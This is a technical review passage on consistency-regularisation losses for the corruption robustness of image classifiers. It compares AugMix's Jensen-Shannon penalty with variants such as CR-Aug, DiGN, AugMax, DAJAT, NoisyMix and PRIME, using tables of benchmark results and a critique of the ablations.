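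The JSD was not among these measures, but Wu, Si and colleagues (2022) included it in their comparison in *Augmentation-induced Consistency Regularization for Classification*. Their method, CR-Aug, makes two augmented copies of each example, trains the classifier on both with the original label, and penalises the difference between its predictions for them. They tried it with flipped CIFAR-10 images and with a task of recognising which of 60 people is speaking. Their comparison also included the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors of class probabilities.

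| Clean accuracy | KL divergence | JSD | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2% ± 0.5 | 84.3% ± 0.6 | 84.9% ± 0.6 |
| Speaker recognition | 97.1% ± 1.1 | 96.4% ± 1.1 | 99.4% ± 0.2 |

On images, the three measures perform about equally well. The cosine distance did better on speech, but Wu and colleagues report searching over consistency weights only for that measure. The same weight has a different effect with different measures, since the two-view JSD is only about a quarter of the KL divergence when predictions nearly agree. They also measured only clean accuracy. Neither comparison gives reason to think that the JSD is better or worse than other measures for robustness to corruptions.

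### Stopping the gradient on one view

Stopping the gradient means treating one view's prediction as a constant when computing the update. Training then moves the other view's prediction towards it. Wu and colleagues took the idea from methods that learn image representations by comparing two views without labels. Such methods can collapse into giving every image the same output, and stopping the gradient helps to prevent this.

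In CR-Aug, stopping the gradient on one of the two copies raised accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.5% to 99.4% on speaker recognition. In one run without the stopped gradient, accuracy fell to zero after five passes through the data. Wu and colleagues interpret this as collapse, but a network that always gave the same answer would still be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1.7% of the time on speaker recognition, so a numerical failure is also possible.

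The size of the gain is hard to explain. Both copies come from the same random process and the cosine distance is symmetric, so on average each copy contributes half of the penalty's gradient. Stopping the gradient through one copy should therefore have the same average effect as halving the consistency weight from 1 to 0.5. With the stop and a weight of 1, accuracy was 84.2% on images and 99.2% on speech, compared with 83.2% and 97.5% without the stop. Something other than the penalty's average strength must explain the difference, perhaps instability early in training.

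Whether to stop the gradient matters more when the two views differ in kind. Holding the clean prediction fixed prevents the consistency term from pulling it away from its label, which helps when the label is correct but does harm when it is wrong. When the loss contains labels, the risk of collapse alone is not a strong reason to stop the gradient. AugMax and DAJAT, later methods described below, train successfully without doing so.

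### The label as one of the distributions

CR-Aug applies the label to both augmented copies. This corrects confident mistakes that the JSD barely affects, but it also teaches the network the wrong class when an augmentation has changed what the image shows.

Englesson and Azizpour removed the separate classification loss altogether and included the label in the divergence. They wrote the label as a distribution $e_y$ that gives class $y$ a probability of 1, and gave it a weight $\pi$ between 0 and 1. With a single prediction $p$, the loss is

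$$L_{JS} = \frac{H(\pi e_y + (1-\pi)p) - (1-\pi)H(p)}{-(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}.$$

The numerator is the JSD with unequal weights. The label's own entropy is zero, so it does not appear. The denominator only rescales the loss, so that it approaches the cross-entropy $-\ln p_y$ as $\pi$ goes to 0 and $1 - p_y$ as $\pi$ goes to 1. The second limit is half the sum of the absolute differences between the prediction and the label, and the literature calls this sum the mean absolute error. Working out the formula for several predictions gives these values:

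| Probability of the labelled class | Cross-entropy | $\pi = 0.1$ | $\pi = 0.5$ | $\pi = 0.9$ | Half the absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.04 | 1.52 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 3.10 | 1.92 | 1.38 | 0.99 |

Cross-entropy and absolute error differ mainly when the network gives the labelled class a low probability, as a good network should if the label is wrong. As that probability approaches zero, cross-entropy grows without limit, while absolute error never exceeds a fixed value.

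Absolute error has a stronger property too. Add $1 - p_k$ over all $K$ possible labels and the total is always $K - 1$, whatever the network predicts. If a label is wrong with probability $\eta$, and every wrong class is equally likely, the expected loss is

$$(1-\eta)(1-p_y) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\big[(K-1) - (1-p_y)\big] = \Big(1 - \frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)(1-p_y) + \eta.$$

This is the loss for correct labels, multiplied by a constant and shifted by another. As long as $\eta$ is below $(K-1)/K$, the same classifier minimises both losses.

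The disadvantage of absolute error, $1 - p_y$, is that the network learns slowly. Its derivative with respect to the labelled class's logit is $-p_y(1-p_y)$, compared with $-(1-p_y)$ for cross-entropy. An untrained network on CIFAR-100 gives the correct class a probability of about 0.01, so this gradient is about a hundred times smaller than with cross-entropy. Intermediate values of $\pi$ are a compromise between learning quickly and ignoring wrong labels.

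#### Adding more views

The generalised JSD loss compares the label with the predictions for two or more augmented views, which share the remaining weight $1-\pi$ equally. For two views with predictions $p_2$ and $p_3$ and average $\bar{p}$, the divergence splits exactly into

$$JSD_\pi(e_y, p_2, p_3) = JSD_\pi(e_y, \bar{p}) + (1-\pi)\,JSD(p_2, p_3).$$

The first part of the loss compares the label with the average prediction, and the second is an ordinary consistency term. After rescaling, the consistency term has weight $-1/\ln(1-\pi)$, which is 9.5 at $\pi = 0.1$, 1.4 at $\pi = 0.5$ and 0.4 at $\pi = 0.9$. The setting $\pi$ therefore controls both the tolerance of wrong labels and the strength of the consistency penalty.

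Englesson and Azizpour measured resistance to wrong labels in training, which is a different property from robustness to corrupted images at test time. They changed some training labels at random and tested the networks on clean images. These are the average accuracies of five ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100:

| Random labels | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.6% | 65.7% | 55.8% | 44.4% | 10.7% |
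| JSD loss, one view | 78.0% | 75.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% | 45.1% |
| Generalised JSD loss, two views | 79.3% | 78.1% | 75.7% | 70.2% | 44.5% |

With up to 60% of labels random, including the label in the divergence gave most of the improvement over cross-entropy, and adding a second view raised accuracy by roughly another three to six points. When 40% of the labels were instead changed to a related class, such as bicycle to bus, accuracy was 49.4% with the one-view loss, 49.5% with cross-entropy and 63.7% with the two-view loss. On 50 classes from a collection of web images, with naturally occurring mistakes in about 20% of the labels, accuracy was 70.7% with cross-entropy, 74.6% with one view and 78.0% with two.

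A further test separates the effect of the consistency term from that of the extra view. With 40% random labels, training with one view gave a validation accuracy of 71.0%. Comparing the label with the average of two predictions, without the consistency term, lowered accuracy to 68.7%, and adding the term raised it to 74.3%. Botev and colleagues similarly found that averaging probabilities over views lowered accuracy unless they also penalised disagreement.

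The consistency term helped more on mislabelled images than on correctly labelled ones. In another experiment with 40% random labels, using the two-view loss only for mislabelled images raised validation accuracy from 71.5% to 74.1%. Using it only for correctly labelled images raised accuracy to 72.9%, and using it for all images raised it to 74.7%. Using more than two views helped only when few labels were wrong. At 60% random labels, the extra views reduced accuracy, possibly because too few correct labels remained to stop the network from making nearly uniform predictions.

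The theory does not explain the benefit of consistency, because Englesson and Azizpour prove full robustness to random labels only in the limit where $\pi$ goes to 1, where the weight of the consistency term goes to zero. They also report no results on corrupted images, so their gains are not evidence that the generalised loss would improve on AugMix.

### Gaussian noise at several strengths

Noise remains one of AugMix's weaker points. DiGN, the Gaussian-noise method of Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, varies the noise level so that the network can't adapt to a single strength. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus 0.2 or 0.3 times the KL divergence from the clean prediction to the noisy one.

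ResNet-18 networks were tested on non-Gaussian noise, which included impulse and shot noise on all benchmarks and speckle noise on the CIFAR benchmarks. Tiny ImageNet consists of 64×64-pixel images. "Labelled noise" means training on the noisy copies with their labels and no consistency term.

| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, noise | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, noise |
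|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3% | 60.3% | 75.8% | 30.6% | 59.1% | 24.5% |
| AugMix | 94.9% | 85.0% | 76.4% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 31.3% |
| Labelled noise | 91.6% | 89.9% | 67.8% | 65.5% | 51.3% | 37.3% |
| DiGN | 93.6% | 90.9% | 72.8% | 68.4% | 56.0% | 39.5% |

Most of the improvement on noise came from training on noisy images. DiGN, the consistency version, added one to three points on noise and two to five on clean images. Part of the gain on clean images probably comes from applying the label to them, whereas the other version applies it to noisy images. DiGN was also better calibrated on noisy CIFAR-100 images, with an RMS calibration error of 9.0%, against 12.3% for labelled noise and 17.4% for AugMix.

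Varying the noise strength also seems to help. An earlier method that trains on noise of one fixed strength reached 85.2% on noisy CIFAR-10 images and 57.9% on noisy CIFAR-100 images. Both figures are well below the labelled-noise results in the table, even though the method had the advantage of averaging its predictions over ten noisy copies of each test image.

DiGN's advantage is limited to certain corruptions. Over all corruption types on the CIFAR benchmarks, its accuracy was one to four points below AugMix's, depending on the network. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, for example, DiGN reached 85.1% accuracy with a calibration error of 10.6%, while AugMix reached 87.9% with a calibration error of 2.5%. Adding the AugMix penalty to DiGN's loss raised accuracy to 90.0%, so the two protect against partly different corruptions.

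The noise results also somewhat overstate DiGN's robustness. Shot and speckle noise resemble the Gaussian noise used in training, and Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis chose DiGN's settings for high accuracy on the noise corruptions themselves.

### Adversarial perturbations and TRADES

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker chooses to make the network misclassify it. Usually, no pixel value may change by more than a limit $\varepsilon$, often 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. To find a perturbation, an attack computes how each pixel affects the loss, changes each pixel value by a small step in the direction that increases the loss, reduces any total change larger than $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and repeats.

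Adversarial training runs an attack like this on every training image. TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, minimises

$$-\ln p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} KL\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the consistency weight. DiGN's loss has the same form, except that it averages over random noise where TRADES takes the worst perturbation.

A successful adversarial attack often makes the network confidently contradict its prediction on the clean image. The KL divergence still gives a large gradient in that case, while the JSD gives a very small one, so the KL divergence is the more natural choice for adversarial training. The argument for the KL divergence is weaker with AugMix's random views, because some of them no longer show the object.

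Training a classifier to resist attacks only partly protects it against corruptions. In the experiments of Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, TRADES raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 60.3% to 77.8%, which was still below AugMix's 85.0%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 83.8%.

### AugMax: searching for the hardest mixture

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, a different team from the one behind the squared-logit penalty, applied the idea of a worst case to AugMix's own augmentations. AugMax draws the operations in the three chains at random, as AugMix does. It then searches for the chain weights and the share of the clean image that make the blend hardest to classify:

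1. Start from random values for the three weights and the clean share.
2. Compute the cross-entropy of the blended image and its gradient with respect to these four numbers.
3. Change the numbers in the direction that increases the loss, keeping the weights positive with a sum of one and the clean share between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat for up to ten steps, or five on ImageNet.

The weights must sum to one, so the search has only three degrees of freedom, compared with 3,072 pixel values for an ordinary attack on a CIFAR image. The result is still a blend of recognisable images.

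The network sees the clean image $x$, an ordinary AugMix view $\tilde{x}$ and the hard view $x^*$, and the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\ln p_y(x) - \ln p_y(x^*)\big] + \lambda\,JSD\big(p(x), p(\tilde{x}), p(x^*)\big),$$

with $\lambda$ usually 10 or 12. The label now applies to the hard view as well as the clean one. This should matter, because hard views are the most likely to produce the confident mistakes that the JSD hardly corrects. The consistency term still contributes: lowering $\lambda$ from 10 to 1 reduced CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 90.7% to 88.9%.

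#### Separate normalisation statistics

Hard views alone brought only a small improvement, which Wang and colleagues attribute to mixing very different images in training. Most image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers. For each channel (feature map), these layers subtract the mean over the current batch of images, divide by the standard deviation, and apply a learned scale and shift. If a batch contains both clean and heavily altered images, the mean and standard deviation may suit neither group.

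AugMax therefore keeps two sets of batch normalisation, one for clean images and one for augmented ones. It also sends half the channels through instance normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation for each image separately. The researchers tested these changes with both augmentation methods on a Wide ResNet, averaging over three runs:

| Corruption accuracy | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
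|---|---|---|
| AugMix, ordinary batch normalisation | 89.0% | 64.6% |
| AugMix, separate batch normalisation | 89.1% | 64.1% |
| AugMix, separate batch and instance normalisation | 89.7% | 65.0% |
| AugMax, separate batch normalisation | 89.6% | 65.1% |
| AugMax, separate batch and instance normalisation | 90.7% | 66.4% |

The full method gained 1.7 points over AugMix on CIFAR-10-C and 1.8 on CIFAR-100-C. Adding the new normalisation layers to AugMix, without any hard views, accounted for 0.7 and 0.5 points of these gains. The hard views and their labels together added the other 0.9 and 1.3 points. Separate batch normalisation alone did not help AugMix, presumably because its views are close enough to clean images to share statistics with them.

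Larger networks gained more. On a ResNeXt, AugMax raised accuracy from 89.1% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 65.4% to 68.9% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the mCE fell only from 83.1 to 82.6, clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points, and each training epoch took 45% longer than with AugMix.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the views even harder by searching over the strengths of the operations, such as the angle of a rotation, as well as the mixing weights. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 38.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, below the 48.5% from standard training and the 62.7% from AugMix.

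Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis got less favourable results when they trained AugMax themselves. Its accuracy on noisy images was 82.3% for CIFAR-10 and 56.2% for CIFAR-100, compared with 85.0% and 57.0% for AugMix. On clean CIFAR-10 images, its calibration error was 10.8%, compared with 1.5% for AugMix. These tests cover only noise and one type of network, but they suggest that AugMax's advantage depends on the training setup.

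### DAJAT: simple and complex views in adversarial training

Strong augmentation often fails in adversarial training. When Addepalli, Jain and Babu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAugment instead of simple crops and flips, accuracy under attack fell from 50.0% to 48.1% (*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*). They argue that attacks change individual pixel values, so training on images with very different colours and contrast helps the network little against attacks on ordinary images.

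Their method, DAJAT (2022), trains on both kinds of augmentation at once:

1. Make one simple view $x_0$ of the image by cropping and flipping, and $T$ complex views $x_1, \dots, x_T$ with AutoAugment. The recommended number of complex views is two.
2. Attack each view separately, using two steps that increase the KL divergence between the predictions for the view and its attacked copy $\tilde{x}_t$.
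3. Compute the TRADES loss for each view, with the label on the view before the attack.
4. Average these losses and add the JSD between the predictions for all the views before the attack.

The resulting loss is

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big[-\ln p_y(x_t) + \beta\,KL\big(p(x_t)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x}_t)\big)\Big] + JSD\big(p(x_0), \dots, p(x_T)\big).$$

The KL divergence penalises differences between the predictions for each view and its attacked copy, and the JSD penalises differences between the predictions for the simple view and the complex ones. The JSD has a weight of only 1 here, but the network also learns from the label on every view. Simple and complex views use separate batch normalisation layers, and the network uses the layers for simple views at test time. DAJAT also increases the attack limit gradually during training and perturbs the network's weights to make training more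 stable.

Addepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the JSD:

| Views and normalisation | Clean, no JSD | Clean, JSD | Under attack, no JSD | Under attack, JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 simple, 1 complex, separate | 84.55% | 85.60% | 51.45% | 51.27% |
| 1 simple, 2 complex, separate | 85.07% | 85.99% | 51.53% | 51.71% |
| 1 simple, 3 complex, separate | 85.31% | 86.67% | 51.67% | 51.81% |
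| 1 simple, 3 complex, shared | 75.64% | 86.68% | 4.20% | 43.57% |

With separate normalisation, the JSD improved clean accuracy by about one point and hardly changed accuracy under attack. With shared normalisation and no JSD, the network lost almost all its resistance to attacks, and adding the JSD restored most of it. This is the only case in the table where training failed without the JSD and mostly worked with it. Even with the JSD, shared normalisation gave accuracy under attack eight points lower than separate normalisation, whereas the choice had made no clear difference to AugMix.

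DAJAT also improved accuracy on corrupted images. A large Wide ResNet reached 80.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 57.0% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 75.8% and 49.0% for a strengthened version of TRADES. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more varied augmentations, although some of AutoAugment's operations overlap with the benchmark's corruptions. However, AugMix reached about 89% on CIFAR-10-C with a smaller Wide ResNet and no adversarial training, so DAJAT is a poor choice for someone who cares only about corruptions.

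## Adding the consistency term to other augmentations

In AugMix's ablation, adding the JSD term cut corruption error by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.9 points on CIFAR-100-C. Later papers train the same network with and without the term using other augmentations. The effect on corruption accuracy ranges from a gain of more than five points to a loss of nearly three.

### Stacking and additivity

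Two methods stack if using both gives better robustness than using either alone. They are additive if the gain from using both equals the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a network has a corruption accuracy of 50%, method A alone raises it to 60%, and method B alone raises it to 54%. If the two together reach 64%, they are additive. At 62%, they still stack, but their effects partly overlap. At 66%, each makes the other more effective.

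The JSD term can't be tested on its own, because it needs augmented views to compare. If all three views are the same clean image, the predictions are identical and the penalty is zero. A test of additivity therefore has to start with a training setup that already uses some augmentation, and compare the gain from adding the JSD term with the gain from adding another component.

The same gain in accuracy also removes a larger share of the errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 60% to 63% removes 7.5% of the errors, while going from 90% to 93% removes 30%. A smaller gain on top of a better augmentation therefore doesn't by itself mean that the consistency term has become less useful.

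Adding the consistency term usually also changes the number of views of each image and which view has the label, as it probably did in AugMix's ablation. The gains below are therefore mostly the effect of all three changes combined.

### NoisyMix

Erichson and colleagues built NoisyMix from AugMix's augmentations, feature mixup, noise and the JSD term. Feature mixup blends two images inside the network as well as at the input. Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, had already combined it with noise. Each of their training steps works like this:

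1. Pick a layer of the network at random. The input can count as a layer.
2. Run two batches of images through the network up to that layer.
3. Blend the layer's outputs for pairs of images, and blend their labels in the same proportion.
4. Multiply each blended value by a random factor close to 1, then add a small random number.
5. Run the result through the rest of the network and compare the prediction with the blended label.

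If $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ are the layer's outputs for the two images and $r$ is the random share of the first, the network continues with

$$(1 + \sigma_m \xi_m) \odot \big[r\,g(x) + (1-r)\,g(x')\big] + \sigma_a \xi_a,$$

where $\xi_m$ and $\xi_a$ are random noise, $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_a$ set its strength, and $\odot$ multiplies value by value. Suppose one unit outputs 2.0 for a cat and 1.0 for a dog, and $r$ is 0.7. The blend is 1.70. A random factor of 1.1 makes it 1.87, and added noise of −0.05 makes it 1.82. The target is 70% cat and 30% dog.

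NoisyMix's consistency term compares this blend with blends of augmented copies, which use the same $r$ and the same noise.

Erichson and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with ten combinations of these components:

| Augmentation | Feature mixup | Noise | JSD | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-100-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | – | 79.0% | 47.4% |
| – | – | yes | – | 79.1% | 49.5% |
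| – | yes | – | – | 81.8% | 53.2% |
| – | yes | yes | – | 80.2% | 58.7% |
| yes | – | – | – | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| yes | – | – | yes | 80.5% | 66.9% |
| yes | – | yes | yes | 80.9% | 66.7% |
| yes | yes | – | yes | 82.1% | 69.3% |
| yes | yes | yes | – | 80.4% | 68.6% |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 81.3% | 71.9% |

Adding the JSD term to AugMix's augmentations alone raised corruption accuracy by 2.9 points and clean accuracy by 1.4 points. When the network also used feature mixup and noise, the term raised corruption accuracy by 3.3 points and clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

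These gains are close to additive. Compared with the augmentations alone, adding the JSD term gained 2.9 points and adding feature mixup and noise together gained 4.6, a sum of 7.5. Adding all three gained 7.9. The 0.4-point difference is too small to interpret, since five AugMix runs with this network ranged from 65.9% to 67.2%.

The gains from other parts of NoisyMix overlap much more. Compared with standard training, the augmentations gained 16.6 points and feature mixup with noise gained 11.3, but together they gained 21.2, less than the sum of their separate gains (27.9). Feature mixup and noise, however, reinforce each other. Without augmentation, they gained 5.8 and 2.1 points separately and 11.3 together. With augmentation and the JSD already in place, noise alone made no real difference (−0.2 points), but adding it to feature mixup gained 2.6 points.

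Four of the six missing combinations would use the JSD without augmentation, which would be pointless because both blends receive the same noise and would be identical. The other two use augmentation with either noise or feature mixup, but not both, and without the JSD. Because these two are missing, readers can't use the table to separate the JSD's interaction with noise from its interaction with feature mixup.

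The complete NoisyMix and AugMix both use the JSD, so comparing them doesn't show what it contributes. A ResNet-50 trained with NoisyMix reached 52.3% on ImageNet-C, four points above AugMix. The lead shrinks to 1.9 points without the noise corruptions, which resemble the noise used in NoisyMix's training. On CIFAR-100-C, the Wide ResNet's lead averages 17.7 points on the three types of noise and 2.0 points on the other twelve corruption types. NoisyMix also helps beyond noise, raising accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.0% to 45.7%.

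*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) adds regular wave patterns to AugMix and reports better accuracy on noise and digital corruptions. It trains every network with the JSD term, so its results show the effect of improving the augmentation when the term is already in use.

### PRIME

PRIME keeps AugMix's general recipe of random chains and blending but replaces the fixed list of operations. Modas and colleagues use three families of random changes:

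- Filters add to each pixel a random weighted sum of the 3×3 block around it. Depending on the weights, this can change the sharpness, brightness or contrast.
- Warps move the pixels by random amounts that vary smoothly across the image and fall to zero at its borders.
- Colour changes shift each pixel value by an amount that depends only on that value.

PRIME stands for "primitives of maximum entropy". Within each family, Modas and colleagues draw transformations from the most random distribution with a given average strength and smoothness. They chose the strengths by eye, setting them as high as possible while keeping the object recognisable.

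The colour changes turn a value $v$ between 0 and 1 into

$$v + \sum_n \beta_n \sin(\pi n v),$$

with random coefficients $\beta_n$. On ImageNet, $n$ can be as large as 500, so the shift can differ sharply between almost equal values. Take a single wave with $n = 125$ and $\beta = 0.05$. A value of 0.500 becomes 0.550, while 0.504 stays the same. These are neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so the operation can turn a smooth area into something very like noise. This probably explains how PRIME protects against noise without adding any. On ImageNet-100-C, the corrupted version of a 100-class subset of ImageNet, colour changes alone raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on noise from 27.3% to 67.4%.

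PRIME passes the image through three separate chains of up to three operations each, then mixes the three results with the clean image using four random weights. The clean image therefore gets a weight of 25% on average, compared with 50% in AugMix.

Combining the three families of augmentation improves accuracy more than using any one alone, but their gains partly overlap. Without the JSD, filters alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-100-C from 49.7% to 64.1%, colour changes to 59.9% and warps to 53.8%. All three together raised it to 68.8%, a gain of 19.1 points, whereas the separate gains add up to 28.7.

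#### PRIME and AugMix with and without the JSD

Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, a doctoral thesis, compares both augmentations with and without the JSD on the same ResNet-18:

| ImageNet-100-C accuracy | All types | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix, no JSD | 55.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 57.0% | 64.2% | 88.0% |
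| AugMix, JSD | 60.7% | 44.8% | 63.1% | 60.7% | 70.3% | 88.7% |
| PRIME, no JSD | 68.8% | 78.8% | 58.3% | 66.0% | 74.8% | 87.1% |
| PRIME, JSD | 71.6% | 80.2% | 64.5% | 67.0% | 76.7% | 85.9% |

The JSD term added 5.5 points to AugMix and 2.8 to PRIME. For AugMix, this is half of the total improvement over standard training, compared with 12% on CIFAR-10-C and 22% on CIFAR-100-C in the original ablation. AugMix can therefore depend on the JSD term more than it did in those small-image experiments.

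On blur, the JSD helped both augmentations almost equally, by 6.3 and 6.2 points. On the other corruption types, it added 3.7 to 6.1 points with AugMix but only 1.0 to 1.9 with PRIME. Without the JSD, PRIME was barely better than AugMix on blur but far better on everything else, so the term seems to help most where the augmentation alone is weak. Weather doesn't quite fit this pattern, because PRIME was much less accurate there than on noise, yet the JSD still added only a point.

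Adding the JSD term raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points with AugMix and lowered it by 1.2 points with PRIME. PRIME's views contain less of the clean image, and pulling the clean prediction towards them may reduce accuracy more. If so, the strength of the augmentations determines whether the term raises or lowers clean accuracy, but nobody has tested this by varying PRIME's strength while training with the JSD term.

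Modas trained all the networks in this comparison for 100 passes through the data, with the same learning-rate schedule and a batch size of 256. The main difference is that the network processes extra copies of every image when it uses the JSD, and no run without the JSD received a matching amount of extra training. Training PRIME with the JSD for 1.5 times as long raised its accuracy from 71.6% to 72.5%, so some of the 2.8 points could come from processing more images.

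The thesis also reports that a ResNet-18 trained on AugMix images reached 82.8% on CIFAR-10-C without the JSD and 88.6% with it. But the run without the JSD lasted only 30 passes, against 100 for the other, so the gap of 5.8 points mixes the effect of the term with that of longer training. For PRIME on CIFAR-10-C, Modas and colleagues report 89.3% without the JSD and 89.8% with it under the same settings, a much smaller gain than on ImageNet-100-C.

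The choice of augmentation mattered more than the JSD term. PRIME without the JSD beat AugMix with it by 8.1 points on ImageNet-100-C. On the full ImageNet-C, where Modas and colleagues left the JSD out of PRIME to save computation, PRIME led by 6.7 points. They also combined PRIME with DeepAugment, which distorts images with neural networks.

### Vision transformers and ResNets

The networks above are all convolutional. They slide small filters across the image, so a filter responds to an edge the same way wherever the edge appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them in each layer. It has to learn much of what is built into a convolutional network, so it needs more data or stronger augmentation.

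Umakantha and colleagues, in *How to augment your ViTs?*, trained a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 22 and 25 million weights respectively. They tried eight augmentations, each with and without the JSD:

- cropping, colour changes and shifting the image
- RandAugment and AugMix, both without the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C
- Neurofovea, which keeps the area around one point fairly clear and increasingly distorts the rest
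- StyleAug, their own method, with and without extra cropping

StyleAug redraws an image with the colours and textures of another image in the same batch, then blends the result with the original in roughly equal parts. It mostly preserves the original's shapes.

For the transformer, the JSD improved clean accuracy with every augmentation and raised corruption accuracy by close to five points in many cases. For the ResNet-50, it improved both measures with some augmentations and lowered them with others. The best ResNet-50s on corrupted images used RandAugment or AugMix with the JSD. The transformer with StyleAug and the JSD had the highest corruption accuracy of any model, even though the transformers were less accurate than the ResNet-50s on clean images.

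The paired runs differ in batch size as well as in label placement and the number of views. Three views take up more memory, so Umakantha and colleagues reduced the batch size from 400 to 150 for the transformer and from 512 to 200 for the ResNet-50. Because all runs lasted 100 passes through the data, the smaller batches gave the transformer with the JSD about 2.7 times as many updates and the ResNet-50 with the JSD about 2.6 times as many. The peak learning rate stayed at 0.001.

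The transformer may gain more because it has fewer built-in invariances and learns some of the missing ones from the penalty. The extra updates could also explain the larger gain, if the transformer was still far from fully trained after 100 passes. The ResNet-50 received nearly the same increase in updates without a consistent benefit, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the two networks learn at different speeds. Training the transformer without the JSD at a batch size of 150 would help to separate the two explanations.

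The term also changed what the ResNet-50 learned in ways that ImageNet-C doesn't measure. Umakantha and colleagues showed the networks images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat filled with the texture of clocks. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either cue. The JSD term greatly increased shape bias in the transformer and tended to increase it in the ResNet-50.

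They then froze the trained networks and replaced only the last layer, to recognise pet breeds and land types in satellite images. The JSD term generally improved accuracy on both tasks for both networks. It therefore had some useful effect on the ResNet-50, even though the results on corruptions were mixed.

### Synthetic images and style transfer

The least favourable results for the JSD come from an already very strong set of augmentations. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combine three methods:

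- Synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, replace about half of each training pass.
- Style transfer gives some real and synthetic images the colours and textures of paintings.
- TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen operation at a random strength.

On a Wide ResNet, the combination raised accuracy from 48.8% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100-C, and from 24.6% to 48.0% on the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet. Siedel and colleagues then added other methods, including the JSD:

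| | Clean accuracy, no JSD | Change with JSD | Corruption accuracy, no JSD | Change with JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.66% | −0.25 | 91.66% | +0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.40% | −0.33 | 71.56% | −0.76 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 73.07% | +0.27 | 48.76% | −2.94 |

Another table in the paper gives 48.0% instead of 48.76% for the same method on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images. From that figure, the loss is 2.2 points, still the largest change in the comparison.

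Adding the JSD didn't help, and neither did adding Mixup and CutMix together, which lowered corruption accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and by about 2.5 to 2.7 points on the other two benchmarks. But feature mixup and the JSD both helped in NoisyMix, so a method that helps with one set of augmentations may not help with another.

#### Chance and best-of-three reporting

Siedel and colleagues trained each network three times and reported the run with the best average of clean and corruption accuracy. Choosing the best run raises the figures both with and without the JSD, so it doesn't necessarily favour either. But the difference between two best runs is still noisy, with a standard deviation of about $1.06s$ if single runs have a standard deviation of $s$ and the choice depends mainly on corruption accuracy.

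Mintun and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.2 points for AugMix on CIFAR-10-C. If it is similar here, the gain of 0.23 is about what chance would produce. The loss of 0.76 on CIFAR-100-C could also be chance if runs vary by about half a point. The loss of 2.94 on Tiny ImageNet probably needs another explanation, because the standard deviation would have to be about 1.5 points for that loss to lie within two standard deviations of zero. Siedel and colleagues mention fairly high variance between runs when they tuned their method, but 1.5 points would be a lot for a network of this kind.

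#### Too few errors left to correct

A strong augmentation may already teach the network most of the invariance that the JSD would add. If the term simply has fewer errors to work on, it should still remove a similar share of them. The results above give these shares:

| Augmentation and test | Error without JSD | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix, ImageNet-100-C | 44.8% | 12% |
| AugMix, CIFAR-100-C (Wide ResNet) | 36.0% | 8% |
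| AugMix with feature mixup and noise, CIFAR-100-C | 31.4% | 11% |
| PRIME, ImageNet-100-C | 31.2% | 9% |
| PRIME, CIFAR-10-C | 10.7% | 5% |
| Synthetic images and style transfer, CIFAR-10-C | 8.3% | 3% |
| Synthetic images and style transfer, CIFAR-100-C | 28.4% | −3% |
| Synthetic images and style transfer, Tiny ImageNet | 51.2% | −6% |

For AugMix, NoisyMix and PRIME, the share is fairly steady at 8 to 12% on the two benchmarks with 100 classes. The gains of 5.5 points for AugMix and 2.8 for PRIME are much closer when measured this way. The gains on CIFAR-10-C may be small because little is left to correct.

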